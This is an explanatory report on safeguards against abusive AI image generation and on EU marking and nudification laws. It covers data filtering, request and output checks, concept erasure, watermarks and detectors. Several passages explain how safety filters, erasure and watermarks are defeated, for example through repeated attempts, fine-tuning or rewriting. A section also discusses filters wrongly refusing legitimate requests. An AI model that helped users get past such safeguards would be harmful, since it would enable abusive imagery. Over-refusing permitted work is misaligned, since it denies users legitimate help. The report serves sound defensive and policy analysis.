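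A set of images can be balanced by gender and by race but still lack some combinations of the two. For example, a set of 50 white women and 50 Black men is evenly split by both, but contains no Black women or white men. To avoid a similar problem with age, Shen and colleagues applied their target of 75% younger and 25% older people within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise, the model might have met the target by generating young white women and old Black men. The average share of older people was 24.8%, and gender and race stayed as balanced as before.

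This becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. Two genders, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so a batch of 24 images has room for only one of each. The categories also leave people out. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not improve the representation of non-binary or mixed-race people, or address cultural defaults such as showing mostly Western dishes for "appetizing food".

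## Safeguards in models, services and model hosts

Some of the techniques for correcting bias can also stop an image generator from producing abusive pictures. Developers can steer sampling away from unwanted content, edit it out of the model's weights, or remove it from the training data. A company that runs the generator as a service can also check each request and each finished picture.

### Filtering the training data

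OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtering the training data to reduce personal information and explicit material, including sexual content involving minors.

Removing only the forbidden images from the training data is not enough, because image generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no training picture showed this. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine those too. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing all children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

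Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding the children. The best found 94% of them, so a collection with 50 million pictures of children would still contain 3 million after filtering. The researchers then trained models on filtered data and tested them with a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination, a child wearing glasses. They measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

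1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

When r is 1%, a user needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Halving r only doubles that to 598, so a filter has to make success extremely rare before it offers much protection. In these tests, filtering added only a few attempts.

Filtering also harmed ordinary uses. The filtered models had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". Another team had earlier removed every picture containing a person, so its model could not draw people at all. This prevented abuse but would make a commercial image generator far less useful.

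### Checking requests and finished pictures

A company that runs a model on its own computers can inspect every input and output. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a second model examines the prompt together with any uploaded photographs, because a harmless photograph and a short instruction may be objectionable only when combined. The second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

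OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports error rates for the previous version on prompts written to provoke violations. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
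| Violating images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Using two checks helps because they mostly miss different pictures. If their errors in standard mode were unrelated, both would miss

0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 2.9%

of the violating images. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the errors overlap only a little. In thinking mode the checks caught a smaller share, but the model often turned a bad request into an acceptable picture, so there were fewer violating images to catch.

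Ordinary users will see far fewer violations than these prompts produced. But an AI grader decided which images violated policy, so the count excludes any it missed.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of test prompts led to an unsafe picture with one of its two new models and 1.41% with the other. The older Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on the same test, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The Images 2.0 rate is almost double the one in the earlier card, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Some categories also contain few prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which the best model's 0.52% would be one picture.

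### Safety guidance during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts inside the sampler. Besides the usual push towards the prompt y, it adds a push away from a second text, u, which describes unwanted content such as violence or nudity. In simplified form, the noise prediction becomes

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · {[ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)] − μ · [ε(xₜ, u) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]}

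The last bracket is ordinary guidance towards u, and the minus sign in front of μ reverses it. The strength μ varies across the image and is zero in parts that are not heading towards u, so harmless pictures should change little.

If μ were constant, the idealised distribution would be

guided p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ / p(u | x)^(w·μ)

Suppose two pictures are otherwise equally likely, but u fits one of them four times as well. With w = 4 and μ = 0.5, that picture becomes 4² = 16 times less likely than the other. Safety guidance therefore makes unwanted pictures less likely, but still possible.

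### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure aims to stop a model from depicting a concept, such as an object, style or person, while preserving its other abilities. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) divide the methods into fine-tuning, directly calculated edits to the weights, and interventions during sampling, such as Safe Latent Diffusion.

Erased Stable Diffusion, a fine-tuning method from 2023, trains the reversed push into the weights. For a concept c, it teaches the model to predict

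ε(xₜ, ∅) − η · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

where a frozen copy of the original model supplies the terms on the right and η sets the strength. After training, the word for the concept leads away from it. UCE, the weight edit that Gandikota and colleagues also used against bias, instead makes the word behave like a different one.

Mansi and colleagues' software tests more than whether a concept has been erased, because a model that draws nothing recognisable would pass that test. It also measures image quality, how well other concepts survive, and resistance to deliberate attempts to recover the erased concept.

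In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing horses, dogs, cats, bears and castles, one at a time. The table gives averages for some of the methods. "Related concepts kept" shows how reliably the model still drew, for example, a donkey after horses were erased, with the original model set at 100%.

| Method | Target absent when the prompt names it | Target present when the prompt does not name it | Related concepts kept |
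|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO, a fine-tuning method built to resist attacks | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods removed the named target from more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. Wang and colleagues argue that no better method can escape this trade-off entirely. Let κ be the share of the model's internal signals for the target that overlap with those for other concepts, and ε the highest probability that the target still appears. The average disturbance to other concepts, γ, then satisfies

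γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where L describes how strongly a change in the internal signals can affect the picture. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) must disturb something else. The researchers estimate κ at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, so with the same L the minimum disturbance is about three times as large for dogs. STEREO kept 32% of the concepts related to castles but less than 2% of those related to dogs.

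The bound assumes that other prompts use the shared signals often enough. Even if most of the region for "dog" overlaps with other concepts, that overlap could be a small part of everything the model can draw. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so their figures may not apply to nudity or to particular people.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that some erasure methods only steer a model away from a concept it still contains, while methods that remove the concept more thoroughly do more damage to unrelated concepts.

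Developers can also undo erasure by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might in a routine update. They ran a similar test on unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared after erasure and after the harmless update.

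| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after update | Unsafe content, after erasure | Unsafe content, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

UCE lasted best. For unsafe content, however, it had removed so little in the first place that there was not much to come back.

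Concept erasure has a worse record on newer models. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes erasing several objects at once from SDXL. UCE removed them only by breaking the model. With six other existing methods, the objects were still detectable in 64 to 78% of images, compared with 87% before erasure. The paper's own method reduced this to 8%.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a success rate of about 97% at erasing concepts from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, with only a small loss in how well images match prompts. A competing method reached 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its score for matching images to prompts fell from 25.8 to 14.1. Newer methods seem to erase more with less damage, though developers would need to repeat the tests after every update.

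### Altering photographs before posting them

People can also try to protect their own photographs. PhotoGuard, a tool that MIT researchers presented in 2023, makes changes that are too small to notice but disrupt AI editing. Many editors first use an encoder, E, to turn a photograph x into a compact set of numbers. The tool searches for a change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(g)‖²

while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Here g is an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. The editor then works from numbers that resemble those of the grey picture, so its edit should no longer match the person or the scene.

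How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly editing tools change, because the alteration targets the encoders that existed when the owner posted the photograph. The owner cannot update copies that other people have saved. Later research found that such alterations do not reliably protect pictures. They also do not protect unaltered photographs of the same person, such as older ones or those that friends post.

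### Why open-weight models are harder to protect

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the sampler and decides whether to use safety guidance. No company checks their prompts or pictures. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters are often ineffective for this reason.

Data filtering and concept erasure remain in the downloaded weights, but users can train the model further. Creţu and colleagues express the time that a determined user needs as

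t₁ + t₂ · Q

where t₁ is the time spent adapting the model, t₂ the time to make and judge one picture, and Q the number of attempts. On a company's service, users usually cannot adapt the model, and the company can suspend their accounts after repeated violations, so a safeguard that raises Q can be useful. Nobody counts attempts on a private computer. To protect an open-weight model, developers would have to make adapting it take about as much effort as training a new one, and at present it takes far less. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

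This matters because open-weight models produced most of the wholly generated abusive images in the 4chan study. But a company's control over its model helps only if the company uses that control, as the Grok case showed.

### Removing models from hosting sites

A hosting site can make new files harder to find, but it cannot recall those already downloaded. Civitai's rule against sexual depictions of real people was difficult to enforce because the same model of an actress can produce both ordinary portraits and pornography.

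In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all content depicting real people. This rule should be easier to apply than one that requires moderators to guess how people will use a model, since they only have to recognise that the model depicts a real person.

The ban's effect on supply is harder to establish. Hawkins and colleagues finished their count five months before the ban, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. Links to explicit models of individual people were still circulating on the 4chan board in early 2026, but without an earlier count from that board, they don't show whether the supply had shrunk.

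Banning material from one site can also send its users to another. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes. The page for a popular face-swapping program on GitHub, a site where developers share code, then directed users to MrDeepFakes for technical help.

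Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, including search engines, app stores and payment processors. Some of these serve many sites, so their rules may reach further than a ban by a single host. For example, Civitai changed its policy under pressure from payment companies. A host's ban may still deter casual users even if committed ones move elsewhere. Researchers could test this by counting models on several sites before and after a policy change.

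### Rules for pictures of real people

The main image services all prohibit sexual deepfakes, but their rules depend on consent to different degrees. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* with its enforcement guidance.

| Company | Sexual or intimate images | Other uses of a person's likeness |
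|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibits non-consensual intimate content | Prohibits use without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| SpaceXSI | Prohibits undressing real people or altering their image to show them in a sexual context | Prohibits deceptive impersonation and showing someone in a false light |
| Google | Prohibits pornographic content and treats non-consensual intimate imagery as misuse | Prohibits undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |

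Google also lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse. Neither a photograph nor a prompt shows whether the person agreed, so a service has to either trust the user or refuse the edit. *Creating with Sora safely* describes how OpenAI let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos after stating that everyone shown had consented, though a user could lie about this. OpenAI was stricter about public figures and tried to block depictions of them unless they had set up a likeness themselves and chosen who could use it.

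SpaceXSI's rule against undressing people does not mention consent, which should make it easier to enforce. There is also some evidence that Grok's checks have improved. In June, IBTimes UK reported that researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters added since January had reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably less common on X.

People can complain to Google if someone has used its Gemini app to generate or alter their likeness without permission. According to Google's instructions, they must be adults, upload the image or video and verify their identity with a selfie. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the person responsible, but the victim must request removal of the content separately. Victims also have to find the image or video before they can complain, and it may never leave a private chat.

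### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

Strict rules against sexual edits of real people's photographs prevent few legitimate uses, but general rules about nudity or public figures affect many more. A satirist and a forger may both put a politician's recognisable face into an invented scene, and they differ in whether viewers understand that it is a joke. OpenAI's ban on confusing uses allows an obvious cartoon, but its card for Images 2.5 lists "religious satire" among the content to guard against, alongside compromising fabrications of real people.

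Artists and businesses have complained about refusals. In *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, tong-118 asked for an exception that would let artists depict public figures in traditional styles while keeping the limits on realistic images. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro* on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the image model had blocked ordinary sleepwear. These individual complaints cannot show how common the problem is.

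Medical illustrations pose a similar difficulty because some, such as those of a breast examination, need to show nudity. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, but an automated check has to infer the purpose from the request. Removing images of children from training data could also make a model less useful for illustrating a leaflet about childhood illness.

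Companies have also loosened their rules to reduce these drawbacks. UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, described how OpenAI that spring relaxed its limits on images of real people to maximise "creative freedom". People could supposedly opt out of appearing in generated images, which made them responsible for objecting.

Because most requests are harmless, even a low rate of wrongful blocking can affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is abusive and the checks wrongly block 1% of the rest, they refuse about ten legitimate requests for every abusive one they receive. OpenAI's two system cards report how many unsafe pictures get through but not how often the checks block harmless requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lower miss rate comes from better checks or from refusing more requests.

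## Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

Checks on requests and finished pictures cannot stop every fabrication, and most generated material breaks no rule. Developers and governments therefore try to make generated material recognisable after it spreads. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that software can recognise, or attach a provenance record, which is signed metadata stating how the file was made and edited. If a file has neither, viewers must rely on software that looks for traces of generation, or on their own judgement.

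### Favouring a secret list of words

A text watermark changes how a language model picks each word. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each choice, the program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to put half of the vocabulary on a list. The list looks random and changes from word to word, but anyone with the key can rebuild it. The program then multiplies the probability of every listed word by a constant, e^δ, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. FUDGE uses the same calculation to steer a text towards a chosen tone, but with a classifier instead of a list.

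With δ = 2, the constant is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is listed, the probability of the listed word rises from 0.5 to

7.4 / (7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.88

When the model assigns a 99.9% probability to an unlisted word, the program still picks that word more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects word choice where several words would fit.

A detector needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the list at each position and counts how many words in the text were listed. In a 200-word passage without the watermark, about 100 words should be on their lists by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07. If the detector finds 130, the score is

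z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 passages of roughly 200 word fragments. With δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector identified about 98% of the marked passages and flagged none of the human-written ones. With the weaker setting of δ = 1, it identified about 77%. The theoretical false-alarm rate at z = 4 is about 1 in 30,000, which is far too low for a test of this size to confirm.

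Short texts contain too little evidence. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates the test with a paragraph in which 7 of 8 interchangeable words match the key. Unmarked text would produce at least 7 matches with probability

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ ≈ 3.5%

A teacher who checked 200 honest paragraphs by that standard would wrongly flag about seven of them.

### SynthID and Claude's watermark

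Favouring a list slightly distorts the model's word probabilities. Suppose word A has a probability of 0.6 and word B has 0.4, and only one of them is listed. With δ = 2, the program picks A 92% of the time when A is listed and 17% of the time when B is. The average is about 54%, which is below the original 60%.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this by choosing each word through a tournament. The program draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same word may appear more than once. The key and the preceding words determine each candidate's score. The program then pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with new scores until one word remains.

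A single round with two candidates shows why the probabilities stay the same. Both candidates are A with probability 0.36, both are B with probability 0.16, and there is one of each with probability 0.48. The chance that A wins is

0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84 if the key favours A
0.36 if the key favours B

Since the key is equally likely to favour either word, the average is 0.6, the model's original probability. A detector with the key can still find the watermark because the chosen words have unusually high scores.

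Anthropic uses a version of this method for its language model, Claude. The company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains the choice and compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players still can't predict the moves, but someone who knows pi could recognise where the moves came from by looking at a record of the game.

According to the announcement, the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Its main evidence is a test in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, also reports that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

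Claude's watermark contains no information about the user. It shows only that Claude was probably involved, and it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The signal is weak in code and factual passages, where often only one word is right, and in proofread text, where Claude chooses only the corrections. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

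Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now carry the watermark. On six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Neither document gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot yet judge how far to trust a positive result.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that OpenAI is testing a watermark for ChatGPT's answers.

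### Hiding a pattern in the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the final picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses this to watermark pictures through their starting noise. The method first takes the noise's Fourier transform, which represents it as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. It then replaces some of the wave strengths with a secret pattern of concentric rings and converts the result back into noise. The sampler then runs as usual.

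To check a picture, the detector runs the sampler backwards, with an empty prompt, to estimate the noise it started from. It then measures the average difference between the recovered wave strengths, ŷᵢ, and the secret pattern, kᵢ:

d = (1/n) · Σ |kᵢ − ŷᵢ|

A small d indicates the watermark. Rings look the same from every angle, so the pattern can survive even if someone rotates the picture.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method recognised every unaltered test picture, but only about 69% on average after distortions such as heavy cropping, blurring and compression. That false-alarm rate would also be too high for a large platform, because the method would flag 10,000 of every million genuine photographs.

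Google's image version of SynthID instead uses a trained network to alter the finished picture. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI have both adopted it for generated images. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) notes that Google has made its detector available in Gemini, Chrome and Search. A hidden watermark of this kind showed that Gemini had processed the misleading picture of Alex Pretti, but could not show which details Gemini had invented.

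### How marks disappear or mislead

Editing weakens a text watermark gradually. In the example with 130 listed words, the passage has 30 more than expected. If someone rewrites half of it, the surplus might fall to about 15, giving

z = 15 / 7.07 ≈ 2.1

Unmarked text reaches that score about once in 60 passages. Since the score grows with the square root of the length, the detector would need about 800 words of equally rewritten text to reach 4.2 again. The score can fall further, because changing one word also changes the list for the next word. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

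Image watermarks generally survive small changes, but the EBU warns that SynthID may work poorly after strong compression, heavy filters or substantial edits. In one case it failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image.

Watermarks can also mislead. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that bad actors can forge them and fool many detectors. Even an authentic watermark may give the wrong impression of who did the work. If a journalist writes an article in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry a strong watermark, though all the reporting and arguments are the journalist's own.

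Open-weight models are again the hardest case, because whoever runs the sampler can turn off a watermark applied during sampling. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that later developers can usually remove a watermark built into the model. A watermarking rule is therefore likely to work best on companies and users who already intend to comply.

### What a provenance record proves

Most provenance records follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera or program that supports the standard saves a file, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file's contents change. It puts the hash in a record with statements about how the file was made, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and check the file against the hash. An editing program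 can add a new signed entry that refers to the earlier ones.

A valid provenance record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements in it about that file. Whether those statements are true depends on the signer. A camera can correctly record that it took a photograph at noon, even if it was pointed at a fake picture on a screen.

A missing provenance record does not prove how a file was made, because most files never had one and records are easy to lose. Anthropic says that a file can lose its metadata through format conversion, re-saving or screenshots, among other ways. Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, and that a record saying so survives on a fifth of the generated ones. Of the 900 pictures without such a record, 400 are generated, so a missing record lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 44%.

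Watermarks and provenance records have different weaknesses, so companies increasingly use both. A record can give a detailed history but is easy to remove, while a watermark usually holds little information but remains in a screenshot. Claude attaches C2PA records to the image files it produces, and Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking them.

### Recognising fakes without a mark

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting generated pictures. In a 2025 Microsoft study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. Quiz takers know that some of the pictures are fake, so they may be more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed.

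Detection software often does well in the laboratory but much worse on fakes from the internet. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues measured the drop in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. They scored open-source detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Compared with earlier benchmarks, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which would take a detector that had scored close to 1 down to about the level of guessing.

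Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on the new material did better, but none matched human forensic analysts. The improvement from retraining suggests that detectors need regular updates as generators change. The fakes in this benchmark are two years old, so its figures may overstate how well a detector that hasn't been updated since then works on current fakes.

A company should find it easier to recognise its own output, because it can look for its own watermark or record. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 providers of AI tools, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector correctly identified all the test images from its own generator.

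Public detection tools for text are also scarce. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the family of watermarks that Claude uses, said he was "gratified" that the European law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2 December 2026).

Edits to a small region are especially hard to detect, because most of the pixels come from a real camera. Suppose a detector divides a picture into 400 patches and averages their suspicion scores, each of which varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of

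1 / √400 = 0.05

If generation raises a patch's score by 0.5 on average, the average score of a fully generated picture rises by 10 standard deviations. If only 20 patches are generated, the average rises by 0.025, or half a standard deviation, which is too little to detect.

Judging each patch separately avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. With a 1% error rate per patch, an authentic photograph would produce four false alarms on average. The 4chan researchers needed a separate detector for photographs in which only the clothing had changed.

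### The European duty to mark generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes marking compulsory. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use those systems, for example to publish a video. The table summarises the duties that the European Commission describes.

| Who | What they must do | Exceptions or special rules |
|---|---|---|
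| Providers | Mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it | Standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is generated or manipulated | Special rules for art, satire and fiction |
| Deployers who publish generated text on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is generated or manipulated | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

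The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act requires marks to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". A code of practice published on 10 June requires providers who sign it to use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, chiefly signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets its criteria.

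Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duty applies either way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including 103 that signed the section for providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux. SpaceX and xAI, the companies behind Grok, are not on the list, nor is Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion.

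In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that the code pays too little attention to people who deliberately evade detection. By default, detectors for images, video and audio must be free and open to everyone, so forgers can use them to check whether they have removed a mark. Restricting access would make evasion harder, but ordinary people would then be unable to check a suspicious picture. The code does allow restricted access to detectors for watermarks in free-form text. Friedl also objects that the code makes forensic detectors optional, because only these can help when a forger has stripped the marks or used a system that never added any.

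### Who bears the cost of marking

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks the EU AI Act's marking rule will mostly hurt people who use AI responsibly. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that deepfakes have caused much less deception than people feared, while many people are hostile to any use of AI. A watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how, so critics can use it to accuse someone who only wanted help with editing. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks even proofread text, which the Act exempts, while a publisher may release a fully AI-written article without a label.

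In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Masnick also warns that marking rules could harm people who use no AI. One example is a documentary filmmaker who wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but whose identity the rules might reveal. A detailed provenance record could identify her if it named her camera or editing account. Claude's watermarks and file records contain no identifying information, so this risk depends on what a system records.

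Erz (2026) argues in *On AI Text Watermarking* that many critics misunderstand either the effect of watermarking or the purpose of the law. Anthropic's account partly supports this. When Claude only lightly proofreads a text, the result contains so few of Claude's words that the watermark may be undetectable, and testing with a secret key should lead to fewer false accusations than software that looks for phrases typical of AI. Access to Claude's text detector is also limited for now to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, along with some businesses.

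These points address false positives better than they address the problems a correct detection can cause. Educational organisations can apply for access, and a student who had Claude translate their own essay could be accused of cheating on the basis of a correct detection. Schools would need to treat a positive result as a reason to ask how the student used AI.

The millions of sexualised images that Grok produced in January 2026 make it hard to accept Masnick's claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem". Marking those images would have done little for the people in them, because the harm does not depend on whether viewers believe the pictures. The Mozilla Foundation similarly argues that visible labels may not prevent harm or repair it afterwards. Marking does not correct bias either. If a generator shows nearly every engineer as a man, its pictures may strengthen the association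 between engineers and men even if they are labelled as generated.

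## Laws on deepfake tools, images and likeness

Since labels do little to help victims of sexual deepfakes, lawmakers have also targeted the tools that make these images, the people who make or share them, and the sites that host them. Other proposals would protect a person's face and voice more generally, including against fake endorsements and political forgeries.

### The European ban on nudification tools

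Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each added a version.

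The ban in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Consent must be explicit and apply to that particular use. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. The ban also applies to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law, list data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material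 or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A single prohibited image therefore does not make a general image generator illegal. The provider must also correct reported misuse.

The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures, consensual images, or edits to an existing intimate picture that do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. Doctors may use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. For child sexual abuse material, the law allows for police investigations and authorised safety testing.

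Realistic pictures of partly undressed people are also exempt if they show no intimate parts or explicit activity, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would probably fall outside this ban.

The law is less clear on general-purpose models. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface, and the new ban applies to systems. A company that builds a nudification app on someone else's model is plainly covered. Someone who uploads only a model's weights, or a small LoRA file made to generate images of one woman, could argue that they have not supplied a system. The recitals mention open-source releases when discussing what corrections a provider can reasonably make, but they do not settle whether weights alone count as a system.

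Courts may also have to decide whether personalisation is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the developer of the base model may not be responsible for what a personalised version produces, even though personalising a model takes little effort.

The AI Act's ban on use also leaves out private users. It applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager uses an app to create a fake nude image of a classmate, the app's provider may have broken the AI Act, but any case against the teenager would have to rest on other laws.

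Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For small companies, the AI Act uses whichever limit is lower. A site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most

0.07 × €1,000,000 = €70,000

That may not deter a profitable operator, so the power to take a system off the market probably matters more than the fine.

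National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day its ban on AI nudification took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes this finding to research by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. A first-day count is too early to judge the ban, but later counts can be compared with it.

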